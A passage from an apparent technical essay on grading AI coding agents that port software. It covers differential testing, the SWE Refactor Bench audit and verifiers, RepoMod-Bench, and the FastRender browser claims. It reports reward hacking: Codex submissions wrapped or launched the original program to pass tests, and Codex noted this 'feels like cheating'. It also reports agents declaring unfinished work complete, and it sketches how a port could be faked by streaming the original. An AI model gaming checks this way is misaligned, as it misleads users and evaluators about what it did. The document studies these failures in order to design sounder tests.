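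Stronger agents needed less correction. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 63% of the tasks with an average correction score of 1.38, while MiniMax-2.7 solved 40% with a score of 2.17. Across seven models, the correlation between solve rate and correction score was −0.92. Part of this correlation is almost automatic, since users have more to correct when the work is bad, but it still supports reporting the amount of help as one of the results.

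The correction score would be a poor measure for a port, however, because it doesn't measure how much of the thinking the user did. It counts each explicit correction as 1 and each nudge as 0.2, and nudges include diagnostic information offered as a hint. The correction "Printing leaves out the last page" would therefore count five times as much as a hint that solves the audio problem. These weights suit Wu and colleagues because they want to know how much correcting a user has to do.

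The simulated user can't interrupt the agent in the middle of a turn or see the program's interface, so it would miss many of the on-screen faults in a browser port.

### Unaided and assisted runs

The argument for not helping the agent during a run is that any diagnosis is then its own. An unaided run tests whether the agent, in its harness, can finish the job when no one is available. That is the right test for measuring long-horizon ability, and for anyone who plans to leave an agent working overnight.

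The objection to unaided tests is that people rarely use agents without stepping in. In the *SWE-chat* (2026) sessions, users pushed back against the agent's output in nearly half of turns, while agents asked for clarification in only about 3%. In an unaided test, an agent gets no credit for asking a good question at the right moment, which can be more useful to an employer than a confident guess.

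An assisted run measures how much a person can get done with the agent, and how much time and knowledge that takes. This is mostly what a team choosing a tool needs to know. But the result depends on the person. An expert such as Zoeller might finish a port where a beginner using the same agent would get stuck.

Setting the rules for human help in advance makes assisted runs easier to compare. For example, the tester could grant access and answer factual questions at any time, but would report symptoms only after the agent declares the work finished and would never name a cause. Feng and colleagues instead allow at most three answers and no code.

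A tester can use one long run to measure both what an agent does alone and how much help it needs to go further. The agent works alone until it stops or uses up its budget, and the tester saves a copy of the project and grades it as the unaided result. The tester then gives the least informative help that might let the agent continue, starting with a bug report and giving a diagnosis only if that fails, and records the help in the log. The assisted parts of two such runs are harder to compare than the unaided parts, because the agents get stuck in different places.

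## Grading a port against the original program

A grader can run the original program and record its output as the right answers for the port. Programmers call this differential testing, which means giving two programs the same input and comparing what they do.

The original program determines the correct behavior even in cases that no specification would cover. If a Markdown parser has always treated an unclosed bracket in some odd way, the port must do the same, and the grader doesn't have to decide how unclosed brackets should be handled.

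### Why an untouched copy gets full marks

Most coding benchmarks start with something broken or missing, so a test that fails before the agent's change and passes afterwards is evidence that the agent did the work. But a port starts with a working program, so an unchanged copy passes every test of behaviour. Hong and colleagues call this failure "Blindness".

*RepoMod-Bench* (Li, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) asks agents to translate whole programs from one language to another. In an early trial with ten programs, Codex passed 99.5% of the tests, but only three of its ten submissions were real translations. Five launched the original program and returned its output, and two relied on outside libraries or copies of existing projects. Claude Code attempted nine real translations and scored lower because they had bugs.

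In its reasoning on jq, a command-line tool for processing JSON, Codex judged a complete translation unrealistic and considered running the existing program instead, which it noted "feels like cheating". The prompt didn't yet forbid this, and Codex then decided that users might find it acceptable given the time constraints.

Although an unmodified desktop program won't open in a browser tab, an agent could fake a browser port of LibreCAD by running the desktop version on a server and streaming its window to the page. Every nested dialog would work and every drawing would save correctly, because the user would be operating the original. A grader can catch this by disconnecting the network once the page has loaded.

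### An audit of the source code

SWE Refactor Bench grades a port in three stages. An audit verifies that the agent replaced the old technology, fixed checks compare the port's behaviour with the original's, and six other agents look for differences that the checks missed. The agent under test never sees the checks. Each stage rebuilds the program from the submitted source code, so compiled files left in the workspace can't affect the result.

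The audit consists of five to ten questions per task. For the cmark port from C to Rust, they include whether any C remains in the build, whether the Rust code does the actual work, and whether the agent linked in a ready-made binary. GPT-5.6 Sol reads the old and new source code and answers each question three times, and the majority answer counts. The model must cite evidence for every failure. If a port fails any question, it scores zero.

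Some bad ports are easy to recognise by reading the code. For example, the agent may have copied the C code into a file with a new extension.

A port by Claude Opus 5 passed all 4,184 fixed checks for cmark and seven of the eight audit questions, but it scored zero because the judge considered it a transliteration of the C. It copied the C program's layout field by field and managed memory by hand in "unsafe" Rust, which gives up some of the compiler's memory guarantees.

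Hong and colleagues argue that memory safety is the reason to do this migration, so a port without it fails its purpose. That is a fair reason to reject the port, but an owner who only wanted to get rid of the C compiler might accept it. All five cmark ports that they count as Blindness failed on memory safety alone. These five are among the benchmark's 30 Blindness cases, so not all 30 are agents that skipped the job.

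Two software-engineering researchers checked the judge by assessing 156 submissions from six tasks without seeing its verdicts. They agreed with it on 140 (89.7%). In 14 of the 16 disagreements, the judge was stricter than the researcher. Most of these disagreements made no difference because the ports failed later anyway, and at most two submissions missed the final stage because of the judge's strictness. Each researcher assessed a different three tasks, so the comparison doesn't show how often two people would disagree about what counts as a genuine port.

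### Recorded checks and six adversaries

To make the fixed checks, Hong and colleagues ran each original program on many inputs and recorded its output and exit status. The 20 tasks have 130,118 checks in total. Before using a task, they scored the original program against itself, which exposes any check that gives inconsistent results.

One check comes from Conduit, a web application that agents have to move from the Vue framework to React. The original puts page addresses after a # sign, so a visitor who opens "/" ends up at "/#/". Four models built React versions that stayed at "/". They failed this check and passed the other 21,768. The changed addresses break every existing bookmark and shared link to the site.

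Recorded checks cover only behaviour that somebody thought to record. Hong and colleagues therefore give six agents, which they call verifiers, the source code of both versions and an hour each to find another difference. Five of them search an assigned area, such as a site's routes or the files that an installer creates, and the sixth can look anywhere. A verifier must submit a test that passes on the original and fails on the port, and the result must stay the same when the test is repeated three times.

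One verifier found a difference in a port of the database SQLite to WebAssembly. SQLite can store recent changes in a separate log file, whose name ends in "-wal", with a second file ending in "-shm" alongside it. When a user merges the log into the database and switches back to the ordinary mode, the original deletes both files, but the port deleted only the log.

Another difference came from Go's standard library. The original go-yaml, which reads YAML configuration files, uses that library's date parser, which accepts a comma before fractions of a second. The version written in Zig treated "2001-12-14T21:59:43,10Z" as ordinary text instead of a date. An agent could translate every line of go-yaml perfectly and still make this mistake, because the rule is in Go's standard library.

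Demanding a test that runs is wise, because agents can be poor at finding missing behaviour by reading code. Rank One Labs' *Agent Refactor Reporting* gave agents a finished restructuring of real code with one piece of behaviour removed. When the code had only moved to new modules, agents restored the missing piece in all 36 sessions. On a real rewrite of 2,782 lines, twelve models restored it in only 8 of 74 sessions, and agents that missed an omission often declared the work complete.

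The outcome also depends on which models search for differences. The two verifiers running on Opus 5 found a difference in 56% and 53% of the ports they examined, while the other four found one in 22% to 26%. Without the two Opus verifiers, Hong and colleagues would have accepted 46 ports instead of 28. Anyone who repeats the test with stronger verifiers will get lower scores for the same ports, so anyone who publishes a score needs to name the verifiers.

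### The score and what it rewards

The three stages combine into one formula:

*S* = *A* × *B* × (0.4 + 0.6 × *s*/6)

*A* is 1 if the port passes the whole audit and 0 otherwise. *B* is 1 if it passes every fixed check and 0 otherwise. The last term, *s*, is the number of verifiers that found no difference.

| Port | *A* | *B* | *s* | Score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Untouched copy of the original | 0 | 1 | not run | 0 |
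| Genuine port that fails 1 of 21,769 checks | 1 | 0 | not run | 0 |
| Passes every check, but all six verifiers find a difference | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Passes every check, and four verifiers find nothing | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0.8 |
| Passes every check, and all six find nothing | 1 | 1 | 6 | 1 |

The formula gives a port zero for a fault that the benchmark's designers anticipated, but deducts only a tenth of a point for the same kind of fault if a verifier discovers it. Hong and colleagues use a sliding scale for the verifiers because finding no differences is only evidence, stronger or weaker, that the port matches the original. But a test that reliably fails on the port proves that the port differs. A port that scores 0.8 therefore has at least one known fault.

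For this reason, Hong and colleagues also count the ports they accepted, which are those that none of the six verifiers could break. GPT-5.6 Luna and Qwen 3.8 Max have almost the same score, about 10 out of 100, but Luna's comes from three ports that verifiers broke and Qwen's from two accepted ports. Qwen's result is more useful to somebody who needs a finished port.

### How few ports survive

Eight models attempted the 20 tasks at various effort settings, for a total of 520 runs. The audit passed 340 submissions. Of these, 252 failed at least one fixed check, which left 88 for the verifiers. The verifiers found differences from the original program in 60 and accepted the other 28, which were 5.4% of all runs. When a verifier found a difference, the search typically took only 17 minutes.

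Another 30 submissions passed every fixed check but failed the audit. A grader using only the fixed checks would have reported 118 perfect ports, more than four times as many as the full procedure accepted.

The table shows each model at its best-scoring effort setting. The share of checks passed is an average over all 20 tasks and includes submissions that failed the audit.

| Model | Fixed checks passed | Score out of 100 | Ports accepted out of 20 |
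|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 5 | 92.8% | 47.0 | 5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.1% | 28.5 | 4 |
| Kimi K3 | 93.9% | 19.5 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 73.9% | 15.0 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 89.1% | 10.5 | 0 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 74.7% | 10.0 | 2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 90.7% | 7.0 | 0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 85.2% | 6.5 | 0 |

The share of checks passed is a poor guide to which model delivers finished ports. DeepSeek V4 Flash is only two points behind Opus 5 on that measure but had no port accepted. Many checks cover ordinary behaviour that almost any serious attempt gets right.

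On 13 of the 20 tasks, none of the eight models produced an acceptable port. GLM-5.2, the model that produced the LibreCAD port, had none accepted, which is another reason to test that port properly before calling it complete. The models all predate Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, and current agents would probably do better.

### Should one failed check sink a port?

The argument for a zero is that a port should replace the original without anyone noticing. Other people's programs, scripts and bookmarks depend on the old behaviour, and someone whose link has stopped working isn't helped by the thousands of checks that passed. Hong and colleagues looked at the checks that near-perfect ports repeatedly failed and found real faults behind the failures. In one task, five models scored zero because a Python package's long description came out empty, which would leave the project's page blank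 on PyPI, the public package index.

The rule discards a lot of information, though. In 140 of the 520 runs, the port passed at least 99% of its checks but not all of them, and 18 of those runs failed exactly one check. An agent that worked for ten hours and forgot about the # sign gets the same zero as one that gave up after ten minutes. That difference matters more than almost anything else in the results to someone comparing agents on long tasks. A single bug report might well have been enough to fix the Conduit port.

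Some tasks also have far more checks than others, which seems unfair. GraphHopper, a route planner with about 95,000 lines of code, has 113 checks, while Conduit has 21,769 checks for about 2,300 lines. A port with an independent 0.01% chance of failing each check would pass all of GraphHopper's checks about 99% of the time and all of Conduit's about 11% of the time.

The number of checks seems to matter much less than this. Five of the 26 Conduit ports passed every check. Only two GraphHopper ports did, and the audit rejected both. Failures aren't independent, because one misunderstanding can break hundreds of checks at once, and thousands of other checks may test nearly the same thing.

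A faulty check is a more serious problem, because under this rule it can deny credit to good work. Scoring the original against itself shows that the original can pass, but not that a genuine port can. A check might accidentally depend on the old language, for example by requiring the exact wording of an error message that the new language can't easily produce. SWE Refactor Bench has no reference solutions, and on seven of its tasks no submission passed both the audit and every fixed check. These tasks may just be very hard, but a faulty check could also explain the results.

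Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, argues that a leaderboard should not be trusted without an audit trail. The trail should include the results of test audits, any hidden requirements that the tests assume, and a second score on a cleaned-up set of tasks. OpenAI released the widely used SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 and retired it in February 2026, so even a benchmark curated by a major laboratory can lose its value. For a port, publishing every check that caused a score of zero would let readers judge whether the agent deserved that score.

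Partial credit isn't automatically fairer, because the percentage of tests passed doesn't measure the percentage of the work done. In RepoMod-Bench, an agent using Claude Opus 4.5 translated tokei, a program that counts lines of code, into about 3,200 lines of Go. The translation was competent except that its line counts were off by one, and that bug made 96% of the tests fail. A much shallower translation could have scored higher. In a separate experiment, the pass rate of Claude Code's version of tokei rose from 7.6% to 96.4% over five sessions, mostly because it fixed one bug.

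*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026), a benchmark of 100 change requests for real open-source projects, uses a compromise. Its graders give weighted partial credit, but some requirements are compulsory because a maintainer would reject the change without them. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 67.3%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 63.7%, and the seven models' scores span 35 points. On 80 of the tasks, no model earned full credit in all five of its runs, so a strict pass-or-fail rule would have hidden much of the difference between the models.

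Pigott also tests the graders before any agent attempts the tasks. A reference solution must score 1, and both the untouched repository and a change that does nothing must score 0. Nearly half the tasks come with deliberately lazy or dishonest solutions that the grader must classify correctly. The grader for a port needs the same checks. Before the first run, a tester can submit an untouched copy, a wrapper around the original, and a version with one feature removed, and check that all three fail.

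The choice between the two rules should depend on what the result is for. Someone deciding whether to replace a program that other people rely on should require the port to pass every check, at least for the functions they use. Someone comparing agents should report the strict verdict along with each failed check and the reason it failed, so that readers can tell an agent that forgot a # sign from one that never built half the site.

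### Hidden tests at the program's interface

A rewrite changes the functions inside a program, so tests that call the old functions stop working. Translating those tests by hand is slow and introduces new mistakes. RepoMod-Bench avoids this problem by testing only the program's external behavior, so the same tests work whatever language the agent used. For a command-line program, a test supplies arguments and input, then checks the output and exit code against the expected results. For a web service, it sends requests and checks the replies in the same way.

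The benchmark contains 21 real programs in eight languages, with 11,616 tests and 1.6 million lines of code. Li and colleagues took the tests from the programs' own test suites, removed those that depended on internal details, and confirmed that the original programs passed the rest. The agent gets the source code, an empty folder, and the commands to build and run the program. The tests stay outside its workspace until it has finished.

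Hiding the tests stops an agent from writing code that works only for the inputs it has seen, but it doesn't stop wrappers, which give the right answer to any input. After the early trial, Li and colleagues explicitly banned such shortcuts in the prompt, warned that violations would score zero, and report that the shortcuts disappeared. The ban seems to have worked on those agents, but an audit like the one in SWE Refactor Bench is safer because it doesn't depend on the agent obeying the prompt.

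The main results come from models released in late 2025. Claude Code with Opus 4.5 passed an average of 48.2% of each program's tests. The harness again made a large difference for GPT-5.2, which passed 43.0% in OpenCode but only 30.4% in Codex.

Program size mattered much more. Agents passed 91.3% of tests on programs under 10,000 lines, 66.9% on medium-sized ones and 15.3% on those with roughly 50,000 lines or more. All four agents scored zero on uncrustify, a code formatter of 162,000 lines.

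Some of the large programs were difficult because they need special knowledge as well as a lot of code. Qalculate, for example, contains a symbolic mathematics engine, and no agent produced more than a basic calculator. Agents also stopped far too soon. They had four hours for each program but used an average of between 16 and 39 minutes. Codex stopped after writing 773 lines for uncrustify. For the to-do manager taskwarrior, agents typically built 10 to 12 of the more than 52 commands.

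Stopping early is a failure of long-horizon work that graders can easily measure in a port by counting the missing commands. They can't detect it in a short demo, because nobody has a list of the features the game should have had. Li and colleagues think the agents lacked the planning ability to assess the whole job before starting. That was a reasonable reading of those models, but agents have since worked for far longer, as in Epoch AI's 19-day run.

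RepoMod-Bench leaves out programs with graphical interfaces because their behaviour is much harder to reduce to text. That excludes LibreCAD, FreeCAD and most of the ports that people show off.

### When the output is a picture

A grader can compare two versions of a shooter exactly if both receive the same input at the same moments, even though the game draws dozens of frames a second, plays sound, and responds to every mouse movement.

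One useful example is *Quake-SRP*, a rewrite of id Software's 1996 shooter Quake from C into Rust, compiled to WebAssembly so that it runs in a browser. According to its page, it uses only safe Rust and no outside libraries, which an auditor could check by reading the source. The page also describes a "Classic" preset that matches id's WinQuake engine exactly, and a separate "slop" preset with the port's own changes.

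Keeping the changes separate makes the port much easier to grade. If a developer smooths the movement or alters the menus, every later picture may differ from the original, and a real fault can be hard to spot among hundreds of intended differences. In Classic mode, any difference counts against the port. The controls are an exception because both presets use modern ones. A grader who wants the 1996 controls has to turn them on with a separate command.

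The documentation of another game rewrite, *Rewrite (Python + raylib)*, describes a similar way to handle bugs in the original. The rewrite fixes known bugs by default, but a switch called `--preserve-bugs` restores them for comparison testing, so that its behavior should match the original's.

The page for the Quake port gives no test results, but id Software has published the C source, so anyone can build the original and compare the port with it. The comparison should cover frames, sound and game state, because a port can get one of these right and another wrong.

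Frames are the easiest to compare. The port draws with the processor instead of the graphics card, as WinQuake does, so the picture shouldn't vary with the user's graphics hardware. WinQuake also uses a palette of 256 colours, so each pixel is a single number from 0 to 255. The tester fixes the screen size and the time between frames, feeds both versions the same key presses, and compares every pixel. The first frame that differs shows where to start looking for the fault.

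Quake uses random numbers for things like the spread of a shotgun blast, so two versions with different random number generators will soon diverge even if both are correct. The tester has to give them the same generator and starting value.

Comparing the audio data that each version sends to the sound card is a better test of sound than recording the speakers. It catches effects that start late, play at the wrong volume or come from the wrong side, which a comparison of video frames would miss.

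The state of the game includes the position and health of every monster, the player's ammunition, and which doors are open. A monster behind a wall can take a wrong turn without changing anything on screen, then appear in the wrong place two minutes later. A tester who compares the port's state with the original's at every step finds the mistake when it happens.

Playing back one of Quake's recorded demos tests a port's drawing and sound, but not its game rules. A demo file stores what the game's server sent to the player, such as where each monster was, so playback doesn't run the code that controls the monsters. To test the rules, both versions have to run the game from recorded key presses.

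An exact match is very strong evidence that a port is correct, because small errors tend to grow over thousands of steps. A monster that moves slightly too far, for example, may hit the player when it should have missed. If the port and the original agree on every monster after ten minutes of fighting, the port almost certainly has the rules used in that fight right. Weapons that nobody fired and levels that nobody entered remain untested, so the recordings need to cover the whole game.

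### A check list for a CAD program

Screenshots are less useful for a drawing program. The browser and desktop versions may smooth the edges of lines differently or place letters a fraction of a pixel apart, and no user would care. The drawing itself is a list of lines, arcs, text and dimensions with exact coordinates, so a tester should compare saved drawings wherever possible and use pictures only for what the file doesn't record.

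A test of the LibreCAD port against desktop LibreCAD could look like this.

| Part of the program | Do this in both versions | Compare |
|---|---|---|
| Files | Open 20 real drawings and save each under a new name | Every object, layer and block in the saved files |
| Commands | Type the same commands and coordinates, including trims, offsets and rounded corners | The saved drawings, within a tiny fixed tolerance |
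| Mouse | Click the same points at the same zoom, with snapping on and off | The coordinates that each click produced |
| Undo | Make 50 changes, undo them all, then redo them | The drawing after the undos and after the redos |
| Dialogs | Open every dialog, including those inside other dialogs, and both cancel and accept a change | The settings afterwards and after a restart |
| Display | Show ten fixed views with text, hatching and dimensions | Screenshots, ignoring slight differences along edges |
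| Export | Export each drawing to PDF and SVG | Page size, scale, and the position of lines and text |
| Long session | Replay an hour of mixed actions, some of them while a dialog is open | The saved drawing after every hundred actions |

The long session is meant to catch faults that occur only when events happen in an unusual order, such as a click changing data that an open dialog is waiting to use.

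Two saved files can differ without either being wrong, since a program may include the date or assign object numbers in a different order. The tester can find these harmless differences by first running the whole list on two copies of the desktop version. Anything that differs between those copies needs a looser comparison, or it will count against every port.

Some differences are deliberate, such as the missing splash screen in Magik's port. The tester should write down the permitted differences before the run and include them in the agent's instruction. Hong and colleagues do something similar for their verifiers. For cmark, they list fifteen areas that a verifier may examine and eleven that it may not, and they keep the list consistent with the instruction.

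A sensible scoring rule for this list would give a zero only for serious failures. A port should fail outright if it loses or silently alters part of a drawing, because an engineer might not notice until someone has built from the drawing, but it shouldn't fail over a slightly misplaced toolbar icon. For everything in between, the tester can publish the number of checks passed in each row and a description of every failure.

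After the fixed list, a few agents that can see the screen and use a mouse could each spend an hour looking for further differences. For each difference, the agent would submit a recorded sequence of clicks that gives different results on the desktop and in the browser, and the tester would replay the recording several times before counting the difference.

Some of the port's behavior also can't be checked against the desktop program, which has no browser tab to close by accident, no Back button, and no web page storage limit. If losing an unsaved drawing when the user presses Back should count as a failure, the tester has to write that into the instruction.

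## Counting how much of the code is the agent's work

The size of a finished port depends mostly on the size of the original program. SQLite, which Hong and colleagues use for a port to WebAssembly, has 358,006 lines before the agent starts. If an agent added one small file, the result would have more than 140 times as much code as Fable 5 wrote for Deedy's alpine valley, but the agent would have written almost none of it.

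### Four counts and where to find them

Every line in the finished program should be counted as inherited, changed, newly written, or library code. Inherited lines were in the starting program, and the agent did not change them. Changed lines are the agent's replacements for older ones. Newly written lines have no counterpart in the starting program. Library lines are other people's code that the agent either copied into the project or named as a package for the build to download.

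Git, the version-control program that most projects use, can supply most of these numbers. The tester tags the project as `start` before the run and as `end` after it, then runs `git diff -w -M --numstat start end` to list how many lines the agent added and deleted in each file. The `-w` option ignores changes in spacing and `-M` recognises renamed files, so that spacing changes and renames don't count as new work.

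Git counts an edited line as one deletion and one addition. A rough way to separate edits from new code is to treat the smaller of each file's two totals as the number of edited lines, and any additions beyond that as new lines.

The figures below are invented. They describe a browser port of a desktop drawing program that had 180,000 lines at the start.

| File or folder | Added | Deleted | Changed | Newly written | Library |
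|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| `src/main.cpp` | 60 | 35 | 35 | 25 | 0 |
| `src/dialogs.cpp` | 90 | 20 | 20 | 70 | 0 |
| `src/files.cpp` | 150 | 45 | 45 | 105 | 0 |
| `web/` (new files) | 500 | 0 | 0 | 500 | 0 |
| `vendor/zip/` (a copied library) | 9,400 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9,400 |
| Total | 10,200 | 100 | 100 | 700 | 9,400 |

The agent replaced 100 of the original lines, leaving 179,900 inherited. The finished program has 190,100 lines, of which the agent wrote 800, or 0.4%. It would be true to say that the agent "added 10,200 lines", but 92% of those belong to a compression library.

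In a rewrite, deleted lines are worth counting separately because removing the old technology is part of the job. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Lin describes agents moving Cursor's codebase from Solid to React, two frameworks for web interfaces. The agents added 266,000 lines and deleted 193,000 over more than three weeks. Those two numbers are much more informative than the size of the codebase. Lin notes that the result still needs careful review.

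The tester also needs a rule for which files to count. For every project, Hong and colleagues count the source code under version control, excluding tests, documentation and copied-in libraries. The rule can change the count a lot. Rašić's browser has about 400,000 lines without its tests and more than twice as many with them.

A Git comparison can miss some of the work. A library that the build downloads appears only as a line or two in a package file, so it is better to list such libraries by name. An agent may also modify a second project. In the LibreCAD port, the fixes for dialogs and slow drawing were largely in Qt. Comparing only LibreCAD's source code would leave those out, so the tester should compare every project the agent modified against its original version.

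Git also doesn't record whether a person or the agent typed a line unless the person commits changes under a separate name. A line can count as new in Git even if it took little new thinking. For example, all the Rust code would count as new in the Opus 5 cmark port that failed its audit for copying the C program's layout.

### Does touching more code make a task harder?

A task is presumably harder if the agent has to change more of the program. The results of SWE Refactor Bench, which puts each port through an audit, fixed checks and six verifiers, look like good evidence for this.

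Each of its 20 tasks is a build-toolchain port, a framework rewrite, a platform port or a language rewrite. A build-toolchain port changes the tools that turn the source code into a program, for example from Maven to Gradle. A framework rewrite replaces the framework that organises the application but keeps the language. In the table, the percentage for each stage covers only the runs that reached it.

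| Type | Lines of source code | Passed the audit | Passed all fixed checks | Survived all verifiers | Accepted runs | Score out of 100 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Build toolchain | 19,000–78,800 | 80.8% | 54.0% | 17.6% | 6 of 78 | 31.4 |
| Platform port | 16,000–358,000 | 57.7% | 37.8% | 23.5% | 4 of 78 | 17.2 |
| Framework rewrite | 800–94,800 | 72.5% | 18.9% | 56.0% | 14 of 182 | 12.0 |
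| Language rewrite | 4,400–39,800 | 54.9% | 12.0% | 33.3% | 4 of 182 | 5.6 |

The amount of code the agent has to change fits the scores better than the size of the original program does. Hong and colleagues point out that build-toolchain and platform ports leave the product's own code largely unchanged, while the two kinds of rewrite modify it. Program size doesn't explain why language rewrites have the lowest average score, since none starts from more than 40,000 lines.

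Different kinds of port tend to fail at different stages. Framework and language rewrites have the lowest pass rates on the fixed checks, because an agent that rewrites the product's code can easily break behaviour that the tests cover. Build-toolchain and platform ports pass those checks more often, but the verifiers then find differences in most of the ports that passed. Many platform ports also fail earlier, with the audit alone rejecting 33 of their 78 runs.

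However, the averages for the first two types each depend heavily on one task. Agents averaged 64.6 on moving PyCryptodome, a cryptography package, to a new build system. Without that task, the build-toolchain average falls from 31.4 to 14.8. The platform average depends even more on QuickJS, a small JavaScript engine that agents had to make work on three processor architectures. Agents averaged 49.2 on this task, and without it the platform average is 1.2, well below the average for language rewrites.

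One of the remaining platform tasks, moving SQLite to WebAssembly, is the benchmark's closest match to the LibreCAD port. Only one of 26 runs passed both the audit and every fixed check, and the verifiers then found a way to make that one fail. The average score was 2.3. Agents scored 12.7 on rewriting the compression library zlib from C to Java, which required replacing all 22,700 lines. The port that keeps most of its source code was therefore harder for these agents than the complete rewrite.

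Even small rewrites can be very hard. The smallest language task, sqlparse, has about 4,400 lines, and no run passed all its checks.

The score also exaggerates the advantage of build-toolchain ports, which have the same acceptance rate as framework rewrites, 7.7%. Build-toolchain ports score higher mainly because more of them reached the verifiers, which earns partial credit even if the verifiers find differences.

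Hong and colleagues warn that their results don't rank the intrinsic difficulty of migration projects. A proper test of the premise would compare the number of lines each agent changed with its score on many tasks of the same type. Until somebody makes that comparison, a tester shouldn't treat a small patch as evidence of an easy port.

### Cursor's browser of over a million lines

Cursor's browser, FastRender, shows how misleading a line count can be even when agents wrote a great deal of the code. Lin, the engineer in charge, had hundreds of agents work on it for close to a week in January 2026, and reports that they wrote over a million lines in 1,000 files. Lin told Willison (2026), in *Wilson Lin on FastRender*, that about 2,000 agents were running at once at the peak.

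Getting so many agents to cooperate took several attempts. At first they had equal status and claimed tasks in a shared file, with locks to stop two agents from taking the same task. They held the locks for too long or failed to release them, and 20 agents slowed to the pace of two or three. A version without locks was more robust, but the agents avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes.

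Dividing the roles worked much better. Planner agents explored the code and created tasks, and worker agents each finished one task without considering the rest of the project. The planners kept the tasks separate enough that most commits didn't conflict. Lin also removed an agent role for quality control and conflict resolution, because it created more bottlenecks than it solved.

Lin also let agents make small errors that briefly broke the build and repair them a few commits later, because agents would spend a lot of time waiting for one another if every commit had to compile. Tolerating these errors is a sensible way to keep thousands of agents busy, but it makes publishing a working version important.

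When Cursor first announced its browser, it provided neither a demo that people could run nor a commit known to work. Two days later, in *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence*, embedding-shapes (2026) reported 34 errors when trying to compile the browser and found no clean build among the last 100 commits. The same developer later built a browser with a single agent.

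The 100 failed commits are weaker evidence than they seem. At their busiest, the agents made thousands of commits an hour, so 100 commits could cover just a few minutes of work. Commenters in a Hacker News discussion started by pavlov pointed to a developer who got the browser running after two hours of fixing errors. The browser was evidently closer to working than its 34 errors made it seem, but a person still had to repair it.

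Lin, signing as Wilson, replied on the same forum that the harness could occasionally leave the code incomplete but did converge. He also merged a newer version that fixed the build. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, a post named after Lin's, Willison (2026) describes following the new build instructions and getting a working browser window. The browser displayed Google's home page and Willison's site legibly and mostly correctly, with some obvious glitches.

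Cursor hadn't presented the browser as a finished product. Its chief executive, Michael Truell, wrote that it "kind of works", and one of its engineers told Goldman that he "wouldn't download it and delete Chrome today" (*Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*, 2026).

### Was it built "from scratch"?

Truell also described the rendering engine as "from-scratch in Rust", with a custom engine for running JavaScript. Another Hacker News commenter, nindalf, looked at the list of libraries and disagreed, concluding that the browser was "just servo" with extra steps. The list included an HTML parser and a CSS parser from Servo, a browser engine that Mozilla started, and a package for using the existing JavaScript engine QuickJS.

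That goes too far. In the same discussion, the developer of Taffy, a page-layout library, confirmed that FastRender used it for two modern layout methods, flexbox and grid. But the code for the older block and inline methods seemed custom, though similar to Servo's. Willison also concluded from the visible glitches that the agents hadn't simply wrapped an existing engine.

Lin agreed that the agents could have written some of the borrowed parts themselves, and had begun removing many of the libraries. But he disagreed that the agents had only glued libraries together, because they were also developing the JavaScript engine, much of the layout code, the painting system and text handling. He suggested that "from scratch" could allow any library that other major browsers also use, such as Skia for graphics.

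This is a reasonable definition, but Lin proposed it only after the dispute had begun. He had never told the agents which parts to write themselves, so they chose nearly all the libraries. One agent added QuickJS rather than wait for other agents to finish the browser's own JavaScript engine. Rašić's later rule allows general-purpose libraries but no finished browser engine, so readers have a much better idea of what the agent had to build.

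The four counts would have settled more of the argument than the phrase did, although parts of FastRender are hard to classify. The agents copied Taffy into the project and then edited it, so its lines are library code except for the edits, which a tester could find by comparing the copy with the original. The JavaScript code began with a copy of a parser that Lin had written earlier, so the surviving lines of that copy are inherited. But the agents were developing their own JavaScript engine in the same folder, under `vendor`, where programmers usually keep other people's code. A tester who excluded that folder would have left out some of the agents' work.

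Even the total number of lines is unclear. Lin gave it as over a million, Truell as more than three million, and Willison later as about 1.6 million. The figures may describe different dates or include different files. In April, *Cursor is using AI to build the next Cursor* (Buntz, 2026) reported that the company's chief operating officer was still describing the project as an attempt to "build a browser from scratch".

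Software Improvement Group's *We analyzed the code of Cursor’s AI-built browser FastRender* (2026) estimates that writing this much Rust would take about 110 person-years. The company, which sells tools for analysing code, bases that estimate on the amount of code and average productivity, so it is another measure of the program's size, and needless code increases it. For example, one commenter in nindalf's discussion found the same data type defined in two layout files.

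The company's quality ratings are more useful. FastRender scored 1.3 out of 5 for maintainability, which puts it among the worst 5% of systems the company sees. Changing it would take about four times as long as changing a codebase rated 4. If that is right, each line an agent adds is as much a burden on the next agent as it is an achievement.

The single-agent browser from embedding-shapes is about an eightieth of the size Willison gives for FastRender and uses no Rust libraries, though it relies on the operating system to draw text and images. It laid out Willison's site correctly, with only one image missing. FastRender attempts far more of what a browser does, but its extra code did not make simple pages look proportionately better.

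### What to report beside the line counts

A list of the subsystems the agent changed shows how widely it had to work. In the LibreCAD port, these included startup, dialogs, window drawing, file handling, printing and settings. Editing 800 lines across all of them requires understanding more of the program than writing 800 lines for a single new menu.

Each subsystem on the list should come with evidence that it works, because simply counting subsystems gives full credit for ones that are switched off or faulty. FastRender's list included a JavaScript engine, but one of the agents had switched JavaScript off while others were still building the engine, so the pages in Lin's demonstration loaded without JavaScript. polyglotfacto, also writing on Hacker News, found that the browser's rendering loop didn't correctly follow the web standard on when to run waiting JavaScript callbacks.

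A report should also list the decisions the agent reversed, along with its reasons and the work it had to redo. For LibreCAD, the list would include switching from Asyncify to JSPI and from the ready-made Qt packages to a version built from source.

Git can help find reversals that nobody wrote down. Running `git log --numstat start..end` shows how many lines each commit added, including lines that the agent later removed. Suppose the agent in the invented example added 5,000 lines of its own code over the run. Only 800 are in the finished program, so it replaced or deleted the other 4,200. The tester can then look at the commits where most of those lines were removed. This works only if the agent commits its work often.

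The report should also list the faults that the agent found outside its own code. For LibreCAD, these would include Qt's unreliable file functions and the startup crash in older versions of Emscripten. Upgrading the compiler was enough to fix the crash, so an agent could spend hours diagnosing it and change only one line.

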